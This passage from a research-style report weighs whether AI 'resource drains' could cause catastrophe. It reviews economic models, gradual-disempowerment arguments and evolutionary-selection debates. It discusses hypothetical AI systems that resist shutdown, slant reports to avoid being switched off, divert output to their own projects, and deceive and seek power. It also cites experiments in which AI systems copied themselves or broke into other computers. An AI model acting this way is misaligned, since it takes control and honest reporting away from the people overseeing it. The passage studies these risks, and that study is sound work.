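*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the work, examines a theorem that is closer to resource drains. In a 2015 paper, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a universe divided into regions, with an agent that wants to maximise the total value it assigns to them. If the agent doesn't care about one region, it will strip that region whenever doing so produces resources it can use to gain value elsewhere. If it cares about the region by at most some amount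 *c*, it will still strip it when the gain is larger than *c*. The agent needs no ill will towards anyone who lives there. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning without worrying about their welfare. He adds that designers could make the agent place a high value on the region where people live, and it would then move resources towards them.

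The model also leaves out anything the inhabitants might do. They can't object, so the agent's drain looks peaceful. If they could, the agent would have to choose between giving way and overriding them.

The argument that large drains are takeovers or can be stopped assumes only that a system either resists being stopped or doesn't, so Thorstad's criticism does not refute it. If Thorstad is right, fewer systems will resist, so more of the danger depends on whether people use the off switch.

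### When a resisting system has reasons to hold back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) questions a different step, the inference that a system people can't control will cause a catastrophe. He imagines a superintelligent system that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If people can and will punish theft severely enough, the system will buy the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival system's territory, the system will take less so that they stay.

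People may also have nowhere to go. The system then has to decide whether to take everything now or tax them for ever. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything, *T* the yearly tax, *s* the smaller amount it can take each year after ruining them, and δ the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's. It prefers taxes when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the system will tax people as long as it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient. Even a system that gets only one chance to steal might pay in advance, because people can refuse to produce anything worth stealing. He concludes that total confiscation can happen only if enforcement, escape and patience all fail at once.

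This is a good reason not to equate losing control with losing everything. But the outcome is still more than a drain, because people who pay taxes to a machine they can't remove have lost control. Thompson compares the machine to a rational autocrat and even a slave-owner. If permanent, this arrangement could be an existential catastrophe even with everyone fed.

The argument is also weakest for the systems most relevant to a drain. Thompson's system holds back because people produce something it wants, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agent wants only energy and safety. Thompson suggests that people could bribe an indifferent system to do less damage, and that they would have more reason to do so as the damage grew. But the drain would also be using up the resources they needed for the bribe.

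### Systems that people keep running

The argument that large drains are takeovers or can be stopped assumes that people will try to stop a drain that is ruining them. But many systems could cause a drain together, as with the rival companies' forecasting agents, and their owners could keep them running even though none of the systems resists being stopped.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that competes for customers. Each agent costs its owner $1 million a year and takes $2 million of business from the other companies. Its electricity use also raises power prices, which costs the companies $5 million in total, or $5,000 each. When all the agents run, the business they take from one another cancels out, and every company is $6 million worse off than if there were no agents. Yet a company that switched off its own agent would lose $2 million of business to save just over $1 million,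 so they all keep their agents running. Households on the same grid also pay higher prices, even though they don't run agents.

Each agent is worth having for its owner, but together they achieve nothing. The example shows that this is possible, but not how often real competition works this way or whether it could grow large enough to threaten the resources people live on.

Thompson's model provides part of the explanation. People punish the superintelligent system only if doing nothing would harm them more than punishing it would, so they may reasonably tolerate some harm. But he treats humanity as a single decision-maker, which would switch off all 1,000 agents at once. If 1,000 owners decide separately, each compares the roughly $1 million it would lose by switching off its agent with the $5,000 it would save on electricity. The harm can therefore grow far beyond what anyone would accept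 for the whole group.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) notes that some scholars treat interactions among many AI systems as a third pathway to existential risk, alongside misuse and loss of control. That pathway is much broader than a drain that people keep running, so their view isn't evidence that such a drain would be catastrophic.

Someone who thinks people would stop any ruinous drain can reply that a government could tax the electricity or ban the agents without any machine resisting, and would have more reason to act as the harm grew. This probably rules out many cases, but it replaces a logical argument with a prediction about politics. A government might fear falling behind another country, face lobbying from the agents' owners, or be unable to tell worthless agents from useful ones. The evidence for whether people stop a growing waste in time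 has to come from how they have behaved.

Another reply is that the agents resist as a group even if none does so alone. If companies tended to drop agents whose reports recommend cutting back and keep those whose reports recommend spending more, then after several years almost all the remaining agents would recommend spending more, although none had planned to survive. An agent that slanted its reports to keep running would be contesting control, but these agents aren't, as long as they still stop on command. Owners might find it very hard to tell the two kinds of agent apart, because their reports could be identical.

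## The views that it is part of a slower loss of influence, or that markets would correct it

In the example of the 1,000 companies, the owners keep a worthless race going even though every agent would stop on command. The theory of gradual disempowerment is meant to explain how whole societies could end up in a similar position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no system tries to take over.

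### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts from the claim that governments and markets now mostly produce what people want, though often badly, because people vote, choose what to buy, and do the work. A government that ruins its population loses its taxpayers and soldiers, so even one that ignores elections has to keep people fed and fairly cooperative. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

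AI weakens the dependence by offering a cheaper replacement for people in nearly every role. A state that gets most of its money by taxing wages has a reason to build schools and roads, because both help workers earn more. If most of its money came from taxing AI companies instead, it could neglect the schools without losing revenue. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the same point about society in general (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any mental work a person can).

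In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the theory but doubts that taxes matter so much. He puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel. Even past dictators who controlled whole nations needed people to produce and fight.

The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that replace their workers grow richer and use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. A company or government that holds back falls behind the others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests how this could begin in ordinary offices. Teams of people and AI will win business from people working alone if they are more efficient, even if their work fits human values less well.

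### When people lose their livelihood too

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer get what they need to live, although the economy is more productive than ever.

The first cause of absolute disempowerment is that AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a hectare of wheat earns its owner $2,000 a year, and a computing company offers $20,000 to cover the hectare with solar panels. The owner accepts, and so do the neighbours. Food becomes scarcer, and its price rises until wheat also earns $20,000 a hectare. People whose incomes have grown along with the AI economy can pay that price, but those who have lost the wages they lived on can't, so the panels keep spreading through voluntary sales.

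The second cause is that the supply chains for human goods decay. A factory that makes spare parts for dairy machinery might have fixed costs of $10 million a year. With 100,000 customers, it needs $100 from each to cover those costs, but if the number falls to 10,000 it needs $1,000 from each, which drives away still more. Eventually the factory closes, or its owners switch to making parts for data centres. Even people with money may then find it hard to buy milk. This decay is harder to reverse than a high price, because the engineers and suppliers will have turned to other work.

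Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, since keeping people alive takes a lot of resources. That would be as bad as any resource drain, but the AI activity that caused it would not have to be worthless. The solar panels in the example might power medical research. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to support people could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Keeping "legacy humans" alive might then look irresponsible. People who thought this way would consider the computing the best use of the electricity, and the harm would fall on people who no longer had a say.

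People can also lose their influence without running short of resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which they remain numerous and prosperous but no longer affect the direction of civilisation. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic way to regain their influence, and adds that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to that outcome. A drain on resources that voters could end at the next election would not come close to meeting this definition.

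The theory does help explain how a drain could do permanent harm even if people can halt it, a problem raised earlier in this report. GideonF (2025) argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that people could lose power for good even if AI systems don't resist shutdown. If everyone depends on the systems and whoever stops first would lose too much, being able to shut them down makes little difference.

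### Who would own the machines

The main replies concern ownership. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones on the subject but is "very far from convinced". He asks when people were ever in control, and expects many people to own AI systems that check one another. He argues that society rarely gangs up on anyone except serious criminals, even though a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against everyone else. He sees no reason to think that AI systems would collude against people either, especially across borders.

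Mowshowitz replies that the theory doesn't depend on collusion. AI systems that compete fiercely with one another would still push people out, because anyone who insisted on approving every decision would lose to someone who didn't. Mowshowitz compares this to how checks and balances among people do little for monkeys. This answers the point about collusion well, but it is weaker on ownership, since a person can stop approving decisions and still collect the profits, as most shareholders already do.

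In a reply to Kulveit, Matthew Barnett argues that retired people live on savings and investments without working, and that the law protects them although the rest of society could easily overpower them. He also thinks a peaceful decline in human power could be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats stayed comfortable and nearly everyone else gained.

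Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if AI systems earned a higher return on their capital than people did. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and earn 3% a year, while AI systems start with 1% and earn 10%. If both reinvest everything, the AI systems overtake people after about 70 years. The calculation assumes that AI systems can own property and that they earn more for themselves than they would for a human client.

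Tom Davidson disputes both assumptions in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Competition gives nobody a reason to let machines own capital, because an owner can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the returns. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Davidson therefore expects most people to lose power to a small group of rich owners and officials. If AI reliably did what its owners wanted, the group's members could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that in such a world the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

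Kulveit answered in the comments that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Another commenter explained that this matters more when wages disappear, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also pointed out that income collected in someone's name may not be theirs to spend. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from medieval customs collectors whose revenue the king could use, but today's king cannot use the revenue it collects.

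A third commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave way peacefully after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual decline. The commenter also allowed that some aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire and sincerely came to believe that they should give up power. Persuasive AI could affect its owners in the same way.

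Jedlička (2026) makes a more general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to its effects, as when depositors cause a bank to fail by believing that it will. Fear of AI could therefore lead to mass movements and conflict long before people lost their influence. This is a convincing reason to doubt any smooth decline, but conflict doesn't guarantee that people win, and strikes would be less effective against employers who no longer needed workers.

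Davidson, who tried to make the theory as strong as possible, gives the version closest to a resource drain. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and their systems pursue worthless projects when they can get away with it but don't seek power. To keep up with rivals, people have to use systems that divert more than 99% of what they produce to those projects. Each user could still be better off. If an AI produces 1,000 units and diverts 990, its owner gets 10, which is more than the 5 the owner could produce alone. People come to believe that the projects are harmless or even admirable, and they prefer AI that doesn't tell them otherwise.

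Davidson found the story coherent but unlikely, partly because cultures often change radically as older generations die, whereas the people in the story would go on living. Davidson found it even harder to believe that people would let such a process kill them. In the story, humanity therefore loses most of what it might have done with the universe, but the people alive remain fairly comfortable. That would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

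### Waste that runs out of money

According to the argument that markets correct waste, the total waste can't exceed what people are willing to lose on it, because someone has to pay for every hour of computing. A company that has $600 million in the bank and spends $50 million a month on computing nobody wants can continue for a year. It can then borrow or sell shares, but lenders and investors also want their money back.

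Rising prices tighten this limit as the waste grows. If useless computing takes up a large share of the electricity supply, power becomes more expensive for everyone. A hospital or a bakery can charge its customers more because they want what it provides, but the company with the useless computers has no such customers, so it runs out of money sooner.

The view that markets would correct the problem is a strong argument against the forgotten agents described earlier ruining a country, because their owners would have to overlook a growing bill. The argument is weaker when a profitable business or a government covers the losses, since either can afford them for a long time. Considerable damage may also occur before the money runs out, and more when lenders fail.

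More seriously, the market argument applies only to activity that is useless to whoever pays for it. The 1,000 companies keep running their agents because each agent earns its owner more than it costs. Competitors can rationally spend resources on contests that produce nothing. Markets can also work badly when buyers can't judge the quality of what they buy, as may be the case with many machines.

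### Prices as votes

The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes what an economy without human workers would have to do in order to serve people. Its aim should be to maximise the value of what people consume, with each good weighted by the price they pay for it. For two goods, this means making

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂

as large as possible. Here *x* is the amount of each good left for consumers after machines have used what they need, and *p* is the price at which people buy exactly that amount. A good that never reaches consumers has a price of zero in this sum. A production plan passes the test if no possible small change to it would increase the total value.

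Suppose the two goods are bread and computing. A power station supplies 100 units of electricity a day, and one unit makes either a loaf or an hour of computing. People pay $2 for a loaf and nothing for computing. If 60 units go to the bakery and 40 to the servers, consumption is worth $120. Moving one unit from the servers to the bakery adds $2 and loses nothing, so the plan fails the test. If bread stays at $2 a loaf, the best plan is to bake 100 loaves, worth $200.

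McAllester then uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that separate companies seeking profit can arrive at the same plan. This requires a "shadow price" for each thing that consumers don't buy directly. At the right shadow prices, every active company breaks even and no idle one could make a profit. In the example, the shadow price of electricity is $2. The bakery breaks even because it spends $2 on power and sells its loaf for $2. The server company would lose $2 on every hour of computing, so it closes.

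The theorem doesn't require people to buy from every company. Suppose that the bakery can make four loaves from an hour of computing and one unit of electricity, because it wastes less. The best plan now gives 50 units of electricity to the servers and 50 to the bakery, which makes 200 loaves. Computing has a shadow price of $4 an hour, although no consumer buys any.

Alexander's steel and robot companies would fail the test. They use electricity that could have been used to make bread, and nothing they make reaches a person, so they would run at a loss. The best plan can include a useless loop only if the loop uses nothing that could have been used to make something people want, and such a loop is harmless.

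The theorem describes the best plan but does not show that an automated economy would reach it. McAllester notes that the analysis is static, that a plan can pass the test without being the best one, and that the system steering a real economy might have weaknesses as the economy changes. Companies that mistake useless computing for useful computing could stay far from the best plan for years.

The main objection is that prices measure what people can pay, which may have little to do with what they need. Suppose one rich owner will pay $3 per hour of computing to run a virtual racing stable, while hungry people can pay only $1 per loaf. All 100 units of electricity now go to the servers. The economy passes the test perfectly, but the hungry people get no bread. McAllester acknowledges that rich people have more "voting power" and says prices would reflect human values better if everyone had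 the same basic income, but sets the problem aside.

The racing stable's owner enjoys it, so it isn't a resource drain. It is closer to absolute disempowerment, and it shows that people can starve even in an economy with no waste in the economist's sense. Better markets would not fix this, because the people without bread need income, which would have to come from owning assets or from tax-funded payments.

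In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit also questions whether people's purchases would show what is good for them. Economists usually take people's wants as given, but AI may become very good at changing them. Kulveit compares this to studying the economy of children aged ten and under. Adults protect children from some kinds of persuasion because a child's purchases are a poor guide to what is good for the child, and people surrounded by far more capable AI could need similar protection.

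### Buyers that are not people

The idea that production must eventually serve human customers is open to question. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that ideas that work for the present economy mislead people about AGI. His first example is the division between labour and capital, which gives economists one set of intuitions about workers and another about machines. AGI fits neither, because a factory can produce it like a machine, yet it can also do any worker's job, found companies and pursue projects. Byrnes thinks many economists treat it as another round of automation and so miss what is new.

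In the LessWrong discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a commenter objected that extra demand has to come from somewhere. Byrnes replied with the example of a growing human population, in which newcomers work, earn and buy, so production and demand rise together. He suggested that the same explanation works if the newcomers are AGIs.

The commenter answered that people want some things for their own sake, while a machine buys only to produce. Byrnes replied that human tastes are economically arbitrary. Jeff Bezos earned a fortune from Amazon and spends about $2 billion of it a year on rockets. An economy in which everyone spent their spare money that way would not collapse. An AGI that wanted to cure cancer, or to build paperclip factories the size of a galaxy, could be a customer in the same sense.

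Another commenter said that this depends on whose money is spent. If people spend their own savings on rockets and expect no return, the economy keeps working. But if every large company announced that it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would revise their expectations and the economy would crash. An AI that spends its owner's money on its own projects is like those companies, and the owner's losses will show up in the accounts.

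Each view seems right about a different case. As long as people own the money, an AI that spends it on paperclips will run into the limit that the market argument describes. If AI systems own money themselves, the market will sell them steel as readily as it sells Bezos rocket fuel. McAllester's theorem can't rule this out because it counts only human purchases. If an AI's purchases are counted too, the best plan may include a great many paperclips. Whether markets prevent drains therefore depends on who owns the capital, which is also what Davidson and Kulveit disagree about.

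Another participant in the discussion expected AI systems that own property to eventually account for most of the world's activity. To people, this would look like ordinary prosperity, so almost nobody would oppose it. By the time people were a tiny part of the economy, the systems would not need to fight anyone or stage a takeover. The test from the first section would then depend on whether the systems gave up their property when a government asked for it.

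### Where the four views part

The four views give different answers to six questions, which the following sections take in turn.

1. **Can competition fill an economy with machines that serve no one?** Drains can be a separate kind of catastrophe only if something like this is possible. Those who trust markets expect such machines to run out of paying customers first.
2. **Can unchecked AI output crowd out what people consume?** Markets punish useless work once buyers recognise it. If checking the work costs too much, bad output may keep selling.
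3. **Do capable AI systems drift or pursue goals?** A system that steadily pursues a useless goal has a reason to resist shutdown, which would turn a large drain into a takeover. A system that drifts could waste a great deal without resisting anyone.
4. **How much does AI absorb, and what does it give back?** All four views allow for some waste. They differ over how large it could become, and whether the activity behind it is worthless or merely benefits someone else.
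5. **Could AI use up human attention?** People need time and concentration to supervise machines and governments. If AI takes up too much of both, they could lose influence even with plenty of electricity and food.
6. **Would people notice a growing drain and stop it?** Carlsmith expects them to contain a passive harm before it becomes existential. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might see what was happening and still be unable to act together.

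## Can competition fill an economy with machines that serve no one?

In a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, if buyers don't know what software each machine runs, competition fills the economy with machines that serve no one. Human consumption falls to zero, even though the machines never resist anyone, people can unplug them at any time, and companies are only maximising profit.

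### Machines that make machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good, which stands for everything people want. Companies combine hardware and electricity to produce output, and each unit of output can become either new hardware or consumption goods. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so the economy must replace all of it each round. The supply of electricity is fixed because natural resources are limited. People own both the electricity and the companies.

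A machine is a unit of hardware with AI software that controls only how the machine divides its output. A machine of type *h* makes *h* copies of itself, with the same software, before it makes anything for people. A type-1 machine replaces itself and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. A *self-promoting machine* has an *h* above 1, so it makes more copies than the economy needs. The company that runs a machine decides how much electricity it gets. Ely and Szentes describe this arrangement as apparently the best case for humans. They have in mind robots that build robots and, more loosely, AI systems that help train other AI systems.

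A worked example, which is not in their paper, shows what is at stake. Let *H* be the number of machines and *E* the electricity supply, both in thousands, and suppose that total output is

4*HE* / (*H* + *E*)

With *E* fixed at 1, people can consume whatever remains after the economy has replaced its *H* machines:

4*H* / (*H* + 1) − *H*

A thousand machines produce 2,000 units. Replacing the machines takes 1,000 of these and leaves 1,000 for people, the most that any number of machines can provide. Two thousand machines produce about 2,667 units but need 2,000 for their own replacement, so people get 667. Three thousand machines produce 3,000 units, the highest output of the three, but replacing them takes all of it and people get nothing.

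Ely and Szentes study where competition leads by looking for equilibria and testing whether they are stable. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which every company makes as much profit as it can and supply equals demand for every good. It is *evolutionarily stable* if a few machines with altered software, perhaps from a copying error, cannot spread. In equilibrium, an ordinary machine leaves exactly one successor per round, so an altered machine spreads if it leaves more than one on average.

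### When buyers know the software

If buyers know every machine's type, each type can have its own price. Suppose in the example that an ordinary machine costs 1, a unit of electricity costs 1, and self-promoting machines are worth nothing. A company that runs a type-1.5 machine on one unit of electricity gets two units of output. One and a half units are worthless copies, and the remaining half-unit of consumption goods doesn't cover the electricity bill. No other amount of electricity makes the machine profitable, so the company leaves it unplugged and it makes no copies. The economy stays at 1,000 machines, and people keep consuming 1,000 units.

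Even when buyers know each machine's type, self-promoting machines can spread if prices don't depend on type. Suppose every machine costs 1. The economy is still efficient as long as all machines are ordinary. But a company earns as much from an extra copy of a machine as from a unit of consumption goods, so it has no reason to unplug a self-promoting machine, and such machines spread. Ely and Szentes therefore prove only that some of the efficient equilibria are stable when buyers have full knowledge.

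### When buyers know nothing

If buyers can't tell machines apart, they all have the same price and get the same amount of electricity. In the example, a type-1.5 machine makes one and a half copies in the time an ordinary machine makes one. At that rate, one such machine has a million descendants after 35 rounds. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but any self-promoting machine can upset it.

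The only stable equilibrium is the economy of 3,000 machines. Each machine's software would let it make up to four copies before anything else, but it gets only a third of a unit of electricity, enough for one copy, so no altered machine can spread. A machine that made fewer copies and some consumption goods would die out. Contrary to the market argument, wasteful machines don't run out of money here, because electricity becomes free once no machine can turn it into anything people will buy.

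People might try to scrap the surplus machines. The model assumes that scrapping costs at least a little, but Ely and Szentes add that the results would be much the same if it were free. This is plausible because, if people can't tell the types apart, they scrap the same share of each, and the machines that make the most copies still become a larger part of the total. More and more output then goes into making machines that are later scrapped.

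The economy of 3,000 machines is a purer resource drain than anything in the stories by Alexander, Christiano and Critch. It affects everyone and gives people nothing, and the machines don't contest control. But unplugging them would not end the harm, because no machine that makes consumption goods is left, and people in the model can't write or change software. Real engineers could reinstall an old version, so the disaster is permanent only because the model assumes people can't.

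### When buyers see a noisy reading

Ely and Szentes think the most realistic case lies between these extremes. Buyers can't predict what a machine will do even if they have its code, but they can observe how it performs. Before buying a machine, they see a reading equal to the number of copies the seller's machine made plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. Readings for ordinary machines fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers pay the same price for every machine in this range because they expect all machines in an equilibrium to be ordinary. A reading above 1 + *a* shows that the seller's machine is not ordinary.

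Suppose buyers respond as harshly as possible and destroy all the copies whenever a reading is above 1 + *a*. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is *x* or less. On average, a type-*h* machine then leaves at least

*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

copies that buyers treat as ordinary. If this number is above 1 for any type that the economy has enough electricity to run, machines of that type will spread.

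Suppose the largest error in the example is 0.1 and the errors have a triangular distribution, so small errors are the most common and errors close to 0.1 are very rare. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only if the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. It therefore leaves at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.00495 copies, and the number of its descendants grows by at least about 0.5% a round. They need at most about 2,800 rounds to increase a millionfold.

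More careful measurement can't stop this, because the machine can differ less from an ordinary one. Halving the excess from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the machine's advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter of what it was, so some small enough excess will always leave it with a net advantage. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless the readings are perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines.

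Better measurement does slow the spread. For triangular errors, these are the types with the highest guaranteed growth:

| Largest error in a reading | Copies per machine | Growth per round, at least | Rounds to increase a millionfold, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 10% | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 276,000 |

Making the readings ten times as accurate slows the spread about a hundredfold. How long the spread takes in calendar time depends on the length of a round, which the model does not specify. For factory robots that companies replace every year, 2,800 rounds would take 2,800 years. For software that copied itself every hour, they would take less than four months.

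### Errors, suspicion and records

The proof depends on the shape of the errors. Ely and Szentes assume that their probability density is continuous, which means that it must fall to zero at the largest possible error, as it does for a triangle. Suppose instead that all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives itself away 5% of the time, and its guaranteed growth is 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96, so its numbers could shrink. For errors of this kind, the formula becomes

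*h*(1 + 2*a* − *h*) / 2*a*

which is below 1 for every self-promoting machine whenever *a* is less than ½. The proof then fails. This doesn't show that the efficient economy is stable, because the formula gives only the minimum growth. But if companies really did refuse electricity to every machine with a reading above the limit, the minimum would be the actual average, and self-promoting machines would die out.

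Bell-shaped errors are probably more common in practice than flat errors with a sharp cut-off. A bell curve has no largest error, so any reading could in principle come from an ordinary machine. Suppose the typical error is 0.04 and a machine's reading is 1.5. An ordinary machine would produce that reading only if the error were more than twelve times the typical size, so any sensible buyer would be suspicious. Buyers in the model still pay full price because they are certain that all machines are ordinary, which is a stranger assumption than flat errors. A little suspicion would be enough to stop the worst machines, but it would do much less against a machine that makes 1.01 copies.

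The model also doesn't show how the economy would move from one equilibrium to the other. The stability test covers only the beginning, when self-promoting machines are too rare to affect prices. Ely and Szentes then rule out every other equilibrium in which all companies use the same type of machine. They don't consider a mixed economy, or what buyers would do once, say, one machine in ten was self-promoting and the shops had less to sell.

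The most important omission may be a record of earlier generations. Each reading covers only the output of the machine that made the one for sale. Suppose buyers pooled the readings for every family of machines with the same software. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, 150 readings would put the average of a family whose machines make 1.01 copies each three standard errors above normal, which rarely happens by chance. A family whose machines make 1.001 copies each would need 15,000 readings. But each member adds a reading every round, so a family that began with one machine would have only about 16 members by the time it had produced that many. Buyers could unplug all of them long before they affected anyone's consumption. Families with an even smaller excess would grow larger before anyone noticed, but they would take longer to do so.

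This calculation, which is also not in the paper, assumes that the errors are independent and the records accurate. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh give reasons to doubt that accurate records will exist. An early version of their survey for economists, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), calls the Ely and Szentes result a "stark failure" of the first welfare theorem, which states that competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The revised version leaves the model out but discusses how people might keep track of AI agents. Courts, lenders and tax offices can deal with people and companies because each has a registered identity. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no such system yet. Records would let people observe and punish bad behaviour, but agents might erase or falsify them, and buyers might all crowd towards the few agents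 with long, favourable histories.

The same survey discusses AI agents that shop for people. Their mistakes cancel out if each buyer is small, the mistakes are independent and there is no overall bias. If many companies used the same AI model to choose their machines, these conditions would fail, and the companies could all overlook the same fault.

### Natural selection or breeding

The general idea behind the model is that competition favours whatever copies itself best, even if nobody benefits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions under which natural selection occurs: individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects this selection to produce selfish AI. He argues that companies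 and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to deceive people and seek power.

That would lead to a takeover, whereas Ely and Szentes note that their machines don't compete with people directly. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found the argument so forceful and asked for a formal model of it. Ely and Szentes's model partly answers that complaint.

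*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) gives the best-developed reply. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that the important difference is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, approve and sell, so AI is closer to a domesticated animal than a wild one. It could still be harmful, since people have also bred fighting dogs and could select AI weapons for their deadliness. But competition need not make a product worse. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

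People control reproduction in the Ely and Szentes model too, since a machine can't copy itself without electricity from its owner. The machines are therefore domesticated by the breeding test, yet they still drive out everything people want, because a buyer can't see that a machine makes 1% too many copies the way a breeder can see a dog bite. Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that AI is opaque by pointing out that breeders shaped animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. That is a good answer when only the inner workings are hidden, but it is less convincing when behaviour is also hard to observe, and the two philosophers themselves mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned out to be poisonous.

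They also raise a more serious objection to the model, which is that developers may redesign AI systems from scratch and borrow ideas from rival companies, whereas the self-promoting machines need many generations of nearly exact inheritance. If companies install completely new software every 12 rounds, a machine whose numbers grow by 0.5% a round will be only 6% more common by the time it is replaced. Frequent replacement would be less of a safeguard if the old systems helped to write the new software and passed on their tendency to make copies.

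In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Boudry accepts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he classes even today's evolutionary methods of improving AI as domesticated, because people choose the benchmarks.

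Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that breeding can also go wrong. Evaluators of a very complex system can test only what it does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or broke into other computers to do so. A system that spreads like this needs no buyer, so prices can't restrain it. It is also contesting human control, so the ecosystem scenario is a route to takeover more than to a resource drain.

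Proposals for preventing it vary in strictness. A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research recommends that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far a system can evolve and then decide which controls it needs. Neither would do much about the machines in the Ely and Szentes model, which reproduce only when their owners want them to.

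### Rewarding the machines that help

If people can see which systems help them, they can favour those systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with families of AI systems that share the same underlying software. In each generation, a system either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service for people or spends everything on making more systems. Making people better off does not by itself give the helpful family an advantage, because its rivals benefit just as much from a prosperous population.

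Helping people can be an advantage because a failure occasionally hits a whole family of systems at once, for example through a fault in their shared software or a power shortage, and the systems need help to recover. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, helping works like insurance. A family in which some systems help and others don't can grow faster in the long run than one in which none do, even though helping slows its growth in normal times.

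Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation, and *s* the chance that people restore a helpful system. They restore an unhelpful one by mistake with probability 1 − *s*. If systems can't recover without people, natural selection favours families in which the share of helpful systems is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of a system's resources. If people never make a mistake, a fifth of the systems will be helpful. At 90% accuracy the share drops to about 8%, and below about 86% it is zero.

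Rewards in normal times work much better. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of what a system normally earns. Selection then favours families in which every system is helpful, provided that

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This is much more encouraging than the Ely and Szentes result, in which anything short of perfect accuracy leads to ruin. The main reason is that Lo and Zhao allow only two behaviours, which people can tell apart with fixed accuracy. Ely and Szentes allow machines to differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and the smallest differences are the hardest to see. Rewards should therefore work against an agent that does nothing useful, but may fail against a long series of agents that are each slightly less useful than the last.

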